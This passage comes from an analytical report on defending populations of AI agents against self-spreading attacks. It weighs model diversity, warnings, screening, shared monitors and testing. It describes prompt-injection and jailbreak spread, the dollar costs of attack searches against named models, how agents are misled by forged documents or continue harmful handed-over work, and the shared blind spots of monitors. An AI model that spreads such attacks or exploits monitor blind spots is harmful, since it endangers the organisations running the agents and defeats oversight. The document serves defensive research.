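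The estimate is rough because each model attempted each task only once. A measured rate of 55% on 20 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 34% to 74%, and a measured rate of 0% with a true rate of up to about 14%. Wu and colleagues also measured only one handover, so they did not test whether the second model would pass the harmful plan to a third.

The format limits the result further, because the software presented the unfinished work as the recipient's own earlier steps, whereas Bob's assistant would receive the handover as someone else's work. The harm also seems to have depended largely on the prepared action. When Wu and colleagues cut the session short, GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in 6 of the 22 cases where a complete prepared action remained and in none of the 38 where it didn't. DeepSeek V4 Flash caused no harm in any shortened session, but all of those runs timed out or ended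 unresolved, so they don't show that it recognised the danger. A handover document describes work without containing an action that is ready to run, so it would probably have less influence than these figures suggest. The experiment more closely matches software that switches a running task from one model to another, for example to save money.

### What a separate attack for each model costs

The reply from the firebreak view is that an attacker who can't rely on relays must find a separate attack for each model, which takes effort. *PlanFlip* (2026) studied systems where a checker reviews a planner's plan. It found that a checker running on the same model as the planner shared its blind spot, and it called model diversity "a security prerequisite".

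*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports the effort needed to attack each of its models, including dollar figures. An AI agent, with some human direction, kept revising an attack until it spread beyond the first compromised assistant in more than half of the test runs. The dollar figures cover only the use of the model under attack, not the agent or the people directing it.

| Model attacked | Test runs | Cost | Outcome |
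|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 109 | $1.71 | succeeded |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 372 | $33.18 | succeeded |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 932 | $89.44 | succeeded |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4,002 | $198.58 | succeeded |
| Grok 4.6 | 571 | $58.97 | stopped because of cost |

The effort needed to find an attack doesn't depend only on the model's resistance. The DeepSeek search soon found attacks that spread well, but it continued because the model behaved differently on different companies' servers. It took more than twice as many runs as the Kimi search, but the final attack reached about twice as many DeepSeek assistants as the Kimi attack reached Kimi assistants.

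The unfinished search on Grok 4.6 is hard to interpret. When it stopped, about 20% of runs were passing beyond the first assistant. At the same point the Luna search had reached only about 10%, and it stayed near zero for roughly another 1,500 runs before improving. The paper therefore argues that a longer search would probably have succeeded on Grok too. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on one comparison.

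With these costs we can compare a single-model population with an equal mixture of the four models for which the search succeeded.

| Population | Attack on at least one model | Attacks covering half the agents | Attacks covering every agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B only | $1.71 | $1.71 | $1.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna only | $199 | $199 | $199 |
| Equal mixture, separate attacks | $1.71 | $35 | $323 |
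| Equal mixture, if Luna's attack works on all four | $1.71 | $35 | $199 |

If an organisation switches from GPT-OSS-120B to the mixture, covering every agent becomes 189 times as expensive for the attacker, and getting in becomes no cheaper. If it switches from Luna, covering every agent costs only 1.6 times as much, and getting in costs less than a hundredth of what it did. The firebreak argument is therefore much stronger for an organisation replacing a weak model than for one adding weaker models to a strong one.

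The last row shows the effect of a universal attack. If the attack found on Luna also worked on the other three models, covering the mixture would take no more effort than covering Luna alone. *Share-Borne AI Virus* didn't test each attack on the other models. In the prompt-injection competition, however, attacks that beat the most resistant model worked on each of the other models about half the time or more, so the possibility is serious. An attacker could also send several attacks together, as the Nimda worm did.

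These sums are small, even allowing for the costs they leave out, and $323 would hardly deter anyone with a financial motive. The attacker pays for the search once and can then use the result against many organisations. It may matter more that anyone can run the search privately on an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model can at least see the traffic. The cheapest model to attack in the mixture is GPT-OSS-120B, which is open-weight.

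### Which model is weakest depends on the attack

People on both sides usually assume there is only one weakest model. Wang and Mannby tested 18 models from six developers in a simulation. After each model had answered a question correctly from the original passage, they measured how often it changed its answer because of a forged document, and how often because another agent simply asserted something different. The table shows a selection of the results, and higher figures are worse in both columns.

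| Model | Changed its answer for a forged document | Changed its answer for a peer's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 13% |

Models that were more susceptible to a document tended to be less susceptible to a colleague's word. Across all 18 models, the Spearman correlation, which compares the models' rankings on two measures and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.76. Attacks through a document nearly always succeeded against the newest and strongest models, while attacks that relied on a colleague's word almost never did. The reverse was true of some small, older models. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, with low rates on both.

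It is fairly sensible for a model to change its mind for documents and not for bare claims, so the left-hand column isn't just a list of bad models. Opus 5 changed its answer 91% of the time in the simulation, but when it could search the files itself, it did so only once in 180 trials for each of two kinds of forgery. Much of its apparent weakness may therefore come from having no way to check. The right-hand column also depends on the set-up. In a related test where models could no longer see the passage, Haiku 4.5 adopted a peer's claim in 133 of 180 trials (74%), compared with 28% in the main panel. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned correct answers in 105 of 180 trials of that test even when nobody contradicted it, so part of its apparent gullibility is unreliability.

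Attacks on agents show similar reversals. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the weakest of five models when the self-copying attack on OpenClaw arrived through a web page, but MiniMax-M2.5 was the weakest when it arrived by direct message. GPT-5.4 resisted an ideology but not instructions to take actions. The order doesn't always change. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the four models kept the same ranking by reach when harmful goals replaced the mostly harmless ones. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the models that most often obeyed harmful requests also most often continued harmful work. The ranking seems steadier when only the goal changes within one kind of attack than when the attack arrives by a different route, though GPT-5.4's results are a reason not to rely on this.

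This makes the weakest-model view harder to act on. An organisation that drops the model with the worst score on one test may keep the one that is weakest against the next attack. Any model added because it resists one attack route may also be weak against another.

Opposite weaknesses at first seem to support the firebreak view. Suppose half of an organisation's assistants run on Sonnet 5 and half on Llama 3.1 8B, and the simulated rates hold. A forged document would mislead all the Sonnet assistants but only 8% of the Llama ones, or 54% overall, compared with 100% if every assistant ran on Sonnet. A false claim from a peer would mislead none of the Sonnet assistants and 51% of the Llama ones, or about 26% overall. To mislead more, the attacker would need to use the document on the Sonnet assistants and the claim on the Llama ones, which would mislead about 76% overall.

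An attacker can reach both models with one attack if the assistants relay it. If the Sonnet assistants read the forged document and report its conclusion to the Llama assistants, the Llama assistants receive it as a colleague's claim. They would have rejected the document 92% of the time, but they accept such a claim 51% of the time. One document therefore misleads about 76% of the assistants, and it enters through Sonnet, which most buyers would call the stronger model. A claim that has misled the Llama assistants does not mislead the Sonnet assistants unless it reaches them in a document.

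## Choosing a mix of models and testing it against other defences

Anyone who runs a population of agents has to choose models without knowing what the next attack will look like. The choice is easier in stages, starting with deciding which outcome matters most, then identifying the single model that a mixture would replace, assigning models to agents, and finally working out the cost of keeping several. Some other defences cost less than adding a second developer, and a few have better evidence behind them.

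### The outcome to avoid and the model to beat

Preventing the first breach matters most where one compromised agent can do all the damage. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that in current teams of collaborating agents, an attacker who compromises one agent already has access to the underlying machine and doesn't need to spread to the others. Using models from more developers would only give that attacker more ways in, so such a team is probably safest if every agent runs on the single most resistant model.

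Reach matters more where the damage grows with the number of compromised agents, or where somebody has to clean up afterwards. Once an attack has spread to a large part of a network, Papadopoulos and colleagues warn, owners would have to reset most of the compromised agents at once, because any they missed could compromise the rest again. The best choice can also differ between agents in one organisation. The assistant that pays invoices could run on the most resistant model and read very little from other agents, while the other thirty-nine run on a mixture.

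The mixture then has to beat the best single model the organisation could use, which may not be the one it uses now. Take the earlier pair of models, where the reproduction number (R) is 0.75 if every agent runs on the resistant model and 2.5 if every agent runs on the weaker one. Suppose no attack ever crosses between them, which is the best case for the mixture. The weaker model's agents still compromise each other, at a rate of 2.5 times their share of the population. The mixture therefore has a lower R than the resistant model alone only if fewer than 30% of agents run on the weaker one, or at most eleven of the forty assistants. The best proportion, about nine of the forty, lowers R only from 0.75 to 0.58, and the attack dies out either way. An organisation that can afford a clearly better model for everyone has little to gain from mixing in a worse one.

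### Placing models among agents that read each other

Two organisations can buy the same models in the same numbers and get very different protection. Suppose twenty assistants draft documents and twenty review them. Four reviewers read each drafter's work, and four drafters read each reviewer's comments. Half the assistants run on developer A's model and half on developer B's. An attack compromises 50% of readers that run on the same model as the sender and 5% of readers that run on the other.

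| Arrangement | Readers on the sender's model | R |
|---|---|---|
| All drafters on A, all reviewers on B | 0 of 4 | 0.2 |
| Each role split evenly between A and B, at random | 2 of 4 on average | 1.1 |
| Each project team on one model | 4 of 4 | 2.0 |

The first arrangement stops the attack, and the second lets it grow slowly. The third, which is the clustering by department described earlier, gives the same R as a single model, although the attack can't spread beyond the teams that use the model it started on.

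Computer scientists studied this problem as graph colouring. Each machine is a dot, lines join machines that communicate, and each dot's colour represents its software. The aim is for as few lines as possible to join dots of the same colour. In *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, O'Donnell and Sethu (2004) tested several colouring methods on a network built from their university's email logs, and found that combinations of methods withstood attacks better than any single method. O'Donnell and Sethu (2005) reported that even assigning software at random raised the epidemic threshold, which is how infectious an attack must be to keep spreading, and that planned assignment raised it further.

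*Node Diversification in Complex Networks by Decentralized Coloring* (Garcia-Lebron, Myers and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that needs no map of the whole network. Each machine starts with random software. Machines then switch, one at a time, to whichever software is least common among their neighbours, until none can improve by switching. If AI assistants chose among four models this way, an assistant with ten contacts would end up with at most two on its own model, since four models can't all appear three times among ten contacts. On an email network of 1,133 people, the method left much smaller clusters of connected machines running the same software than random assignment did. The size of the largest cluster is the most machines an attack could reach from one starting machine if it never crossed between kinds of software.

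However, they also found that networks divided into tight groups, as a company with departments might be, were harder to colour well. A random network of 1,000 machines with about 15 links each needed about ten kinds of software to remove nearly all links between machines running the same software, and few organisations would buy from ten developers.

Colouring also assumes that attacks don't transfer between colours, which may be wrong for language models. Even a perfect arrangement can't lower R below the transfer fraction *t* times the single-model R. With random reading, R would approach the same limit as the number of models grew, so two well-placed models can do as much as many badly placed ones. But if *t* is 0.5 in the example above, the best arrangement gives an R of exactly 1.0.

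If the models differ in strength, the most resistant should go first to the assistants with the most readers, and colouring can determine the remaining assignments. *Increasing Network Resiliency by Optimally Assigning Diverse Variants to Routing Nodes* (Newell, Obenshain and colleagues, 2013) gives a small example in which a careless mixture does worse than either system alone. Three customers communicate through routers that run one of two systems, and attackers have a 10% chance of breaking one system and a 15% chance of breaking the other. With the same system on every router, an average of 90% or 85% of the connections between customers would survive, depending on the system. With both systems, 95.7% survived in one arrangement and 83.8% in another, where two of the three pairs of customers could communicate only if both systems held.

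Newell and colleagues found that random mixtures often did worse than the best single system, but they measured surviving connections, not spread, so this doesn't contradict O'Donnell and Sethu. The finding matters for work that passes through several assistants. If A's assistant drafts a report and B's rewrites it, an attacker who compromises either one can corrupt what the customer receives. If the two draft it separately and a person compares the drafts, the attacker has to compromise both.

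An organisation could also keep each agent on its current model and change which agents read each other's messages. *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks* (2020) takes this approach to computer networks, adding or removing links according to the vulnerabilities along each path. For agents, removing a link may be as simple as taking an assistant off a distribution list.

### Paying for several models

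Placements go out of date as people join and change teams. *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that repeating the colouring each time may cause high overheads, and Newell and colleagues recommend choosing the best software for each new machine and leaving existing machines unchanged. Swapping an assistant's model is easier than replacing an operating system, but instructions written for the old model may not suit the new one.

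The number of test runs grows faster than the number of developers because the transfer matrix has a cell for every pair. Adding a fifth model would raise the earlier estimate of 8,000 runs to 12,500.

*Evaluating the Security and Economic Effects of Moving Target Defense Techniques* (2020) assigns backup operating systems to neighbouring machines to maximise expected net benefit, which it calculates from the expected yearly loss without them (the cost of an incident times how often it happens). By the same calculation, if attacks on agents don't spread and damage is proportional to the number of compromised agents, a mixture of equally resistant models leaves the expected loss unchanged, so paying for a second developer brings no benefit on average. Splitting forty assistants evenly among four models is worth the cost only if losing all forty is much more than four times as bad as losing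 ten. It often would be, since losing ten leaves thirty to carry on the work.

### Warnings, fewer readers and screening

Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the agents' instructions warning of "mind viruses, patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". Without the warning, their action payloads compromised about half of the agents exposed to them. The warning prevented nearly all of these compromises, and it remained effective when the researchers evolved new payloads against it. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the compromised one to delete the attack from its own files.

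The evidence for the warning is stronger than for any mixture of models, and a paragraph of text costs almost nothing to add. However, the payloads openly asked agents to copy them, which is just what the warning described, and the researchers call their search for payloads unoptimised. An attack that looks like an ordinary project instruction might get past the warning. The experiments with forged records are mildly reassuring, since a general warning about unreliable files nearly eliminated the errors. Labelling the source of a message may also help. When Papadopoulos and colleagues told agents that they were talking on a social network, far fewer accepted the payloads.

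Limiting the number of readers works regardless of the attack's content. At the success rates quoted earlier, R stays below 1 with up to nine readers for Claude Opus 4.6 but only three for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it also means agents share less, which may defeat the purpose of having them. A large shared channel is the obvious place to start, since people rarely need every assistant to read all of it.

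Limits on what agents can do also help once an attack has spread. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that hard loss limits and an automatic freeze on orders, both outside the language model, prevented the crashes that a fake headline had caused in its simulated market. The trading pause that US exchanges use did not start in any of 300 runs with the headline. The agents in those runs hadn't been compromised, but limits that don't depend on the model should work equally well on agents that have been. None of the 15 published trading designs in the paper describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model.

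Screening would prevent the most spread if it covered the few documents that most agents read. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a fifth of the compromised assistants caused 69% of the hops. A filter that stopped 80% of the attacks in those assistants' documents would prevent about 55% of hops. This estimate is optimistic because the paper identified the worst spreaders afterwards, whereas an organisation would have to predict them from the number of readers. Nobody seems to have tested selective screening on agents.

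The table starts from five readers who each fall half the time, for an R of 2.5, and applies one measure at a time.

| Measure | R | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Four equally resistant models, *t* = 0.1 | 0.81 | calculation; nobody has measured *t* between agents |
| Four equally resistant models, *t* = 0.5 | 1.56 | calculation; nobody has measured *t* between agents |
| Two readers instead of five | 1.0 | calculation |
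| Filter on the top fifth of spreaders, stops 99% of attacks | 0.79 | calculation from simulated offices |
| Same filter, stops 21% of attacks | 2.1 | calculation from simulated offices |
| Warning in the instructions | near 0 | experiment, on overtly self-copying attacks |

In tests by Xu and colleagues, LlamaGuard stopped 99% of one kind of jailbreak and 21% of another, so an organisation that screens documents has to know which kind of attack it expects.

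### Finding agents that are already compromised

Other defences try to detect a compromised agent before it can pass the attack on. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) presents one for attacks like *Agent Smith*, in which a doctored image moves between agents' albums. Before each conversation, an agent privately rehearses it as several invented characters. A clean agent picks different images and gives different answers for different characters, while one holding the doctored image keeps choosing that image and repeating itself. If both the images and the answers vary too little, the software removes the newest image or, for an older infection, repeatedly halves the album to find the doctored image.

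The attack started in 4 of 128 agents and, with no defence, reached all 128. With the rehearsals, it reached at most 7 (5.5%) in 64 rounds, and often none. An earlier defence, which spreads a harmless "cure" image from agent to agent, let the attack reach every agent at some point in most settings. It also made the agents behave alike, because they all kept retrieving the cure.

The rehearsals doubled running time and wrongly flagged 6–7% of clean agents, which would be two or three in a group of forty assistants at every check. In a separate test, the clean-up removed 97.7% of the malicious images but kept only 80.6% of the harmless ones, which would be a serious loss if the album were a year of project notes. Every agent in each population ran the same model, so the study didn't test mixtures. The method also depends on compromised agents becoming repetitive, so it would probably miss an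 assistant that drafts normal handovers and adds one hidden instruction to each.

### Filters and monitors that all the agents share

Companies often put one filter in front of every model they use. Suppose the filter misses 5% of attacks, and each of the four models behind it is independently jailbroken by half of the attacks that get through. The company could instead give each model its own filter, which also misses 5% of attacks but has different blind spots from the others.

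| Outcome of one attack sent to all four models | One shared filter | Four independent filters |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model falls | 4.7% | 9.6% |
| All four fall | 0.3% | 0.00004% |

The shared filter is far better than none, since without it attacks would jailbreak all four models 6% of the time. But it restores part of the monoculture, because any attack that gets past it reaches every developer's model at once. Using several filters instead of one, like using several models, makes it more likely that at least one is breached but less likely that all of them are.

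Adding more monitors doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a monograph by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, derives a "non-diversifiable detection floor", a level of error that remains however many monitors a system has. If five monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their failures overlap like those of the five models in the earlier example, all five miss the same 5% of attacks, and fifty would do no better.

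Using monitors from different developers lowers the floor only as far as it makes their errors less alike. *PlanFlip* found that planners and checkers share blind spots, so it would at least be a mistake to have a model check its own copies. An organisation that uses models from four developers could have each developer's model monitor agents that run on another's.

Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that no monitoring while agents run can lower the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, so only measures taken beforehand can. This follows from their assumption that review can't intercept the irreversible action. Organisations can often make this assumption false, for instance by holding payments and deletions for an hour before they take effect. Nagaraj and Lee say their numbers are illustrative, and the floor is a result about the structure of the problem that gives no estimate of how much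 today's monitors have in common.

### Running documents on small models first

Transfer between models can also help defenders. Cai and colleagues pass each prompt to small, cheap models, with between 125 million and a billion parameters, before the main one. The small models write several draft answers, and an existing filter checks the prompt together with the drafts, then blocks or passes the prompt. Because small models resist jailbreaks poorly, a disguised request that may look innocent can still produce a harmful draft for the filter to detect.

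Compared with a filter that read only the prompt, the drafts reduced missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4%, and the system still judged 98% of harmless prompts correctly. Compared with a filter that read the main model's own answer, they reduced misses by an average of 17.4%, and the decision took 97% less time with a 70-billion-parameter model. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of 33% and 45% respectively, so the method almost certainly did worse than the answer-reading filter in some settings.

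Cai and colleagues tested published chat jailbreaks, so applying the idea to agents is a guess. A small model could read each widely shared document in an isolated copy of an assistant, with no real tools, while a program checks whether the model tries to do anything the document's readers never asked for. This defence depends on attacks that work on strong models also working on weak ones, as attacks that beat the strongest model usually did in the prompt-injection competition. It would miss attacks that work better on strong models, such as the forged documents that misled Claude Sonnet 5 far more often than Llama 3.1 8B. Still, a weak model is probably more useful for screening documents than as one of the forty assistants.

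### A direct test of a mixed population

The organisation still needs to measure how an attack spreads through its own mixture. The test needs an isolated copy of the system with the same assistants and contacts, but with harmless payloads. For four developers, the testers would build six populations of forty assistants: four that each use a single model, one mixture placed at random and one mixture placed by colouring. Everything else stays the same, because a mixture with fewer readers per assistant would look safer even if mixing models had no effect.

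They would then prepare five attacks, one tuned to each of the four models and one tuned to work on all of them. The first four test the firebreak view under conditions that favour it, and the fifth tests what happens when the attacker prepares for the mixture. In the mixtures, each attack would enter once through an assistant running the weakest model and once through a randomly chosen assistant. That gives 20 combinations for the single-model populations and 20 for the mixtures.

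Testers need two kinds of run. In the first, they plant a poisoned document and record whether it compromises any assistant (first breach) and how many it eventually compromises (reach). In the second, they compromise one assistant by hand and count how many clean ones it compromises directly, which gives R. Runs of the first kind can't measure R well because many end without a breach.

The number of runs depends mostly on how uneven the spread is. With the dispersion of 0.79 that *Share-Borne AI Virus* reported, the variance in the number of agents that one agent compromises is R + R²/0.79, or about 1.6 when R is 0.8 and 3.9 when R is 1.4. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each population needs

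*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.6 + 3.9) / (1.4 − 0.8)² ≈ 120 runs

If chance alone decided how many others each agent compromised, 48 runs would be enough to show whether an attack would grow or die out. The published reproduction numbers (R) are each based on only 19 to 30 assistants. With 25 observations, a true R of 1.4 could easily be measured as anything from 0.6 to 2.2, so these figures can't show whether an attack would grow or die out.

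A short trial can also make a mixture look safer than it is. With R at 1.4 and the same dispersion, about 74% of chains die out by themselves, so all five chains in a five-run trial would die out 23% of the time, and a manager might reasonably conclude that the mixture works. Counting later hops adds fewer independent observations than it seems to, because each hop depends on the one before. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that their error bars ignore this dependence and that the real variation is probably larger.

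Measuring R for all 40 combinations at 120 runs each takes 4,800 runs. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports a cost of 2 to 10 cents a run for small offices, so the total would be less than $500. Offices of forty assistants would cost several times that. Measuring first breach takes fewer runs, and about 45 per population would distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 34%. With 40 combinations, some differences will appear by chance, so the testers should name the main comparison beforehand. That comparison should be between the mixture and the best single model, both with the warning in their instructions, since a sensible organisation would include it.

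In a 2025 report for organisations that control all their own agents, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to harm, and combining simulations with observations of the real system. After testing the mixture in the isolated copy, an organisation could introduce it in one department whose documents nobody outside reads, and put a harmless marker in a few files to see how far text travels.
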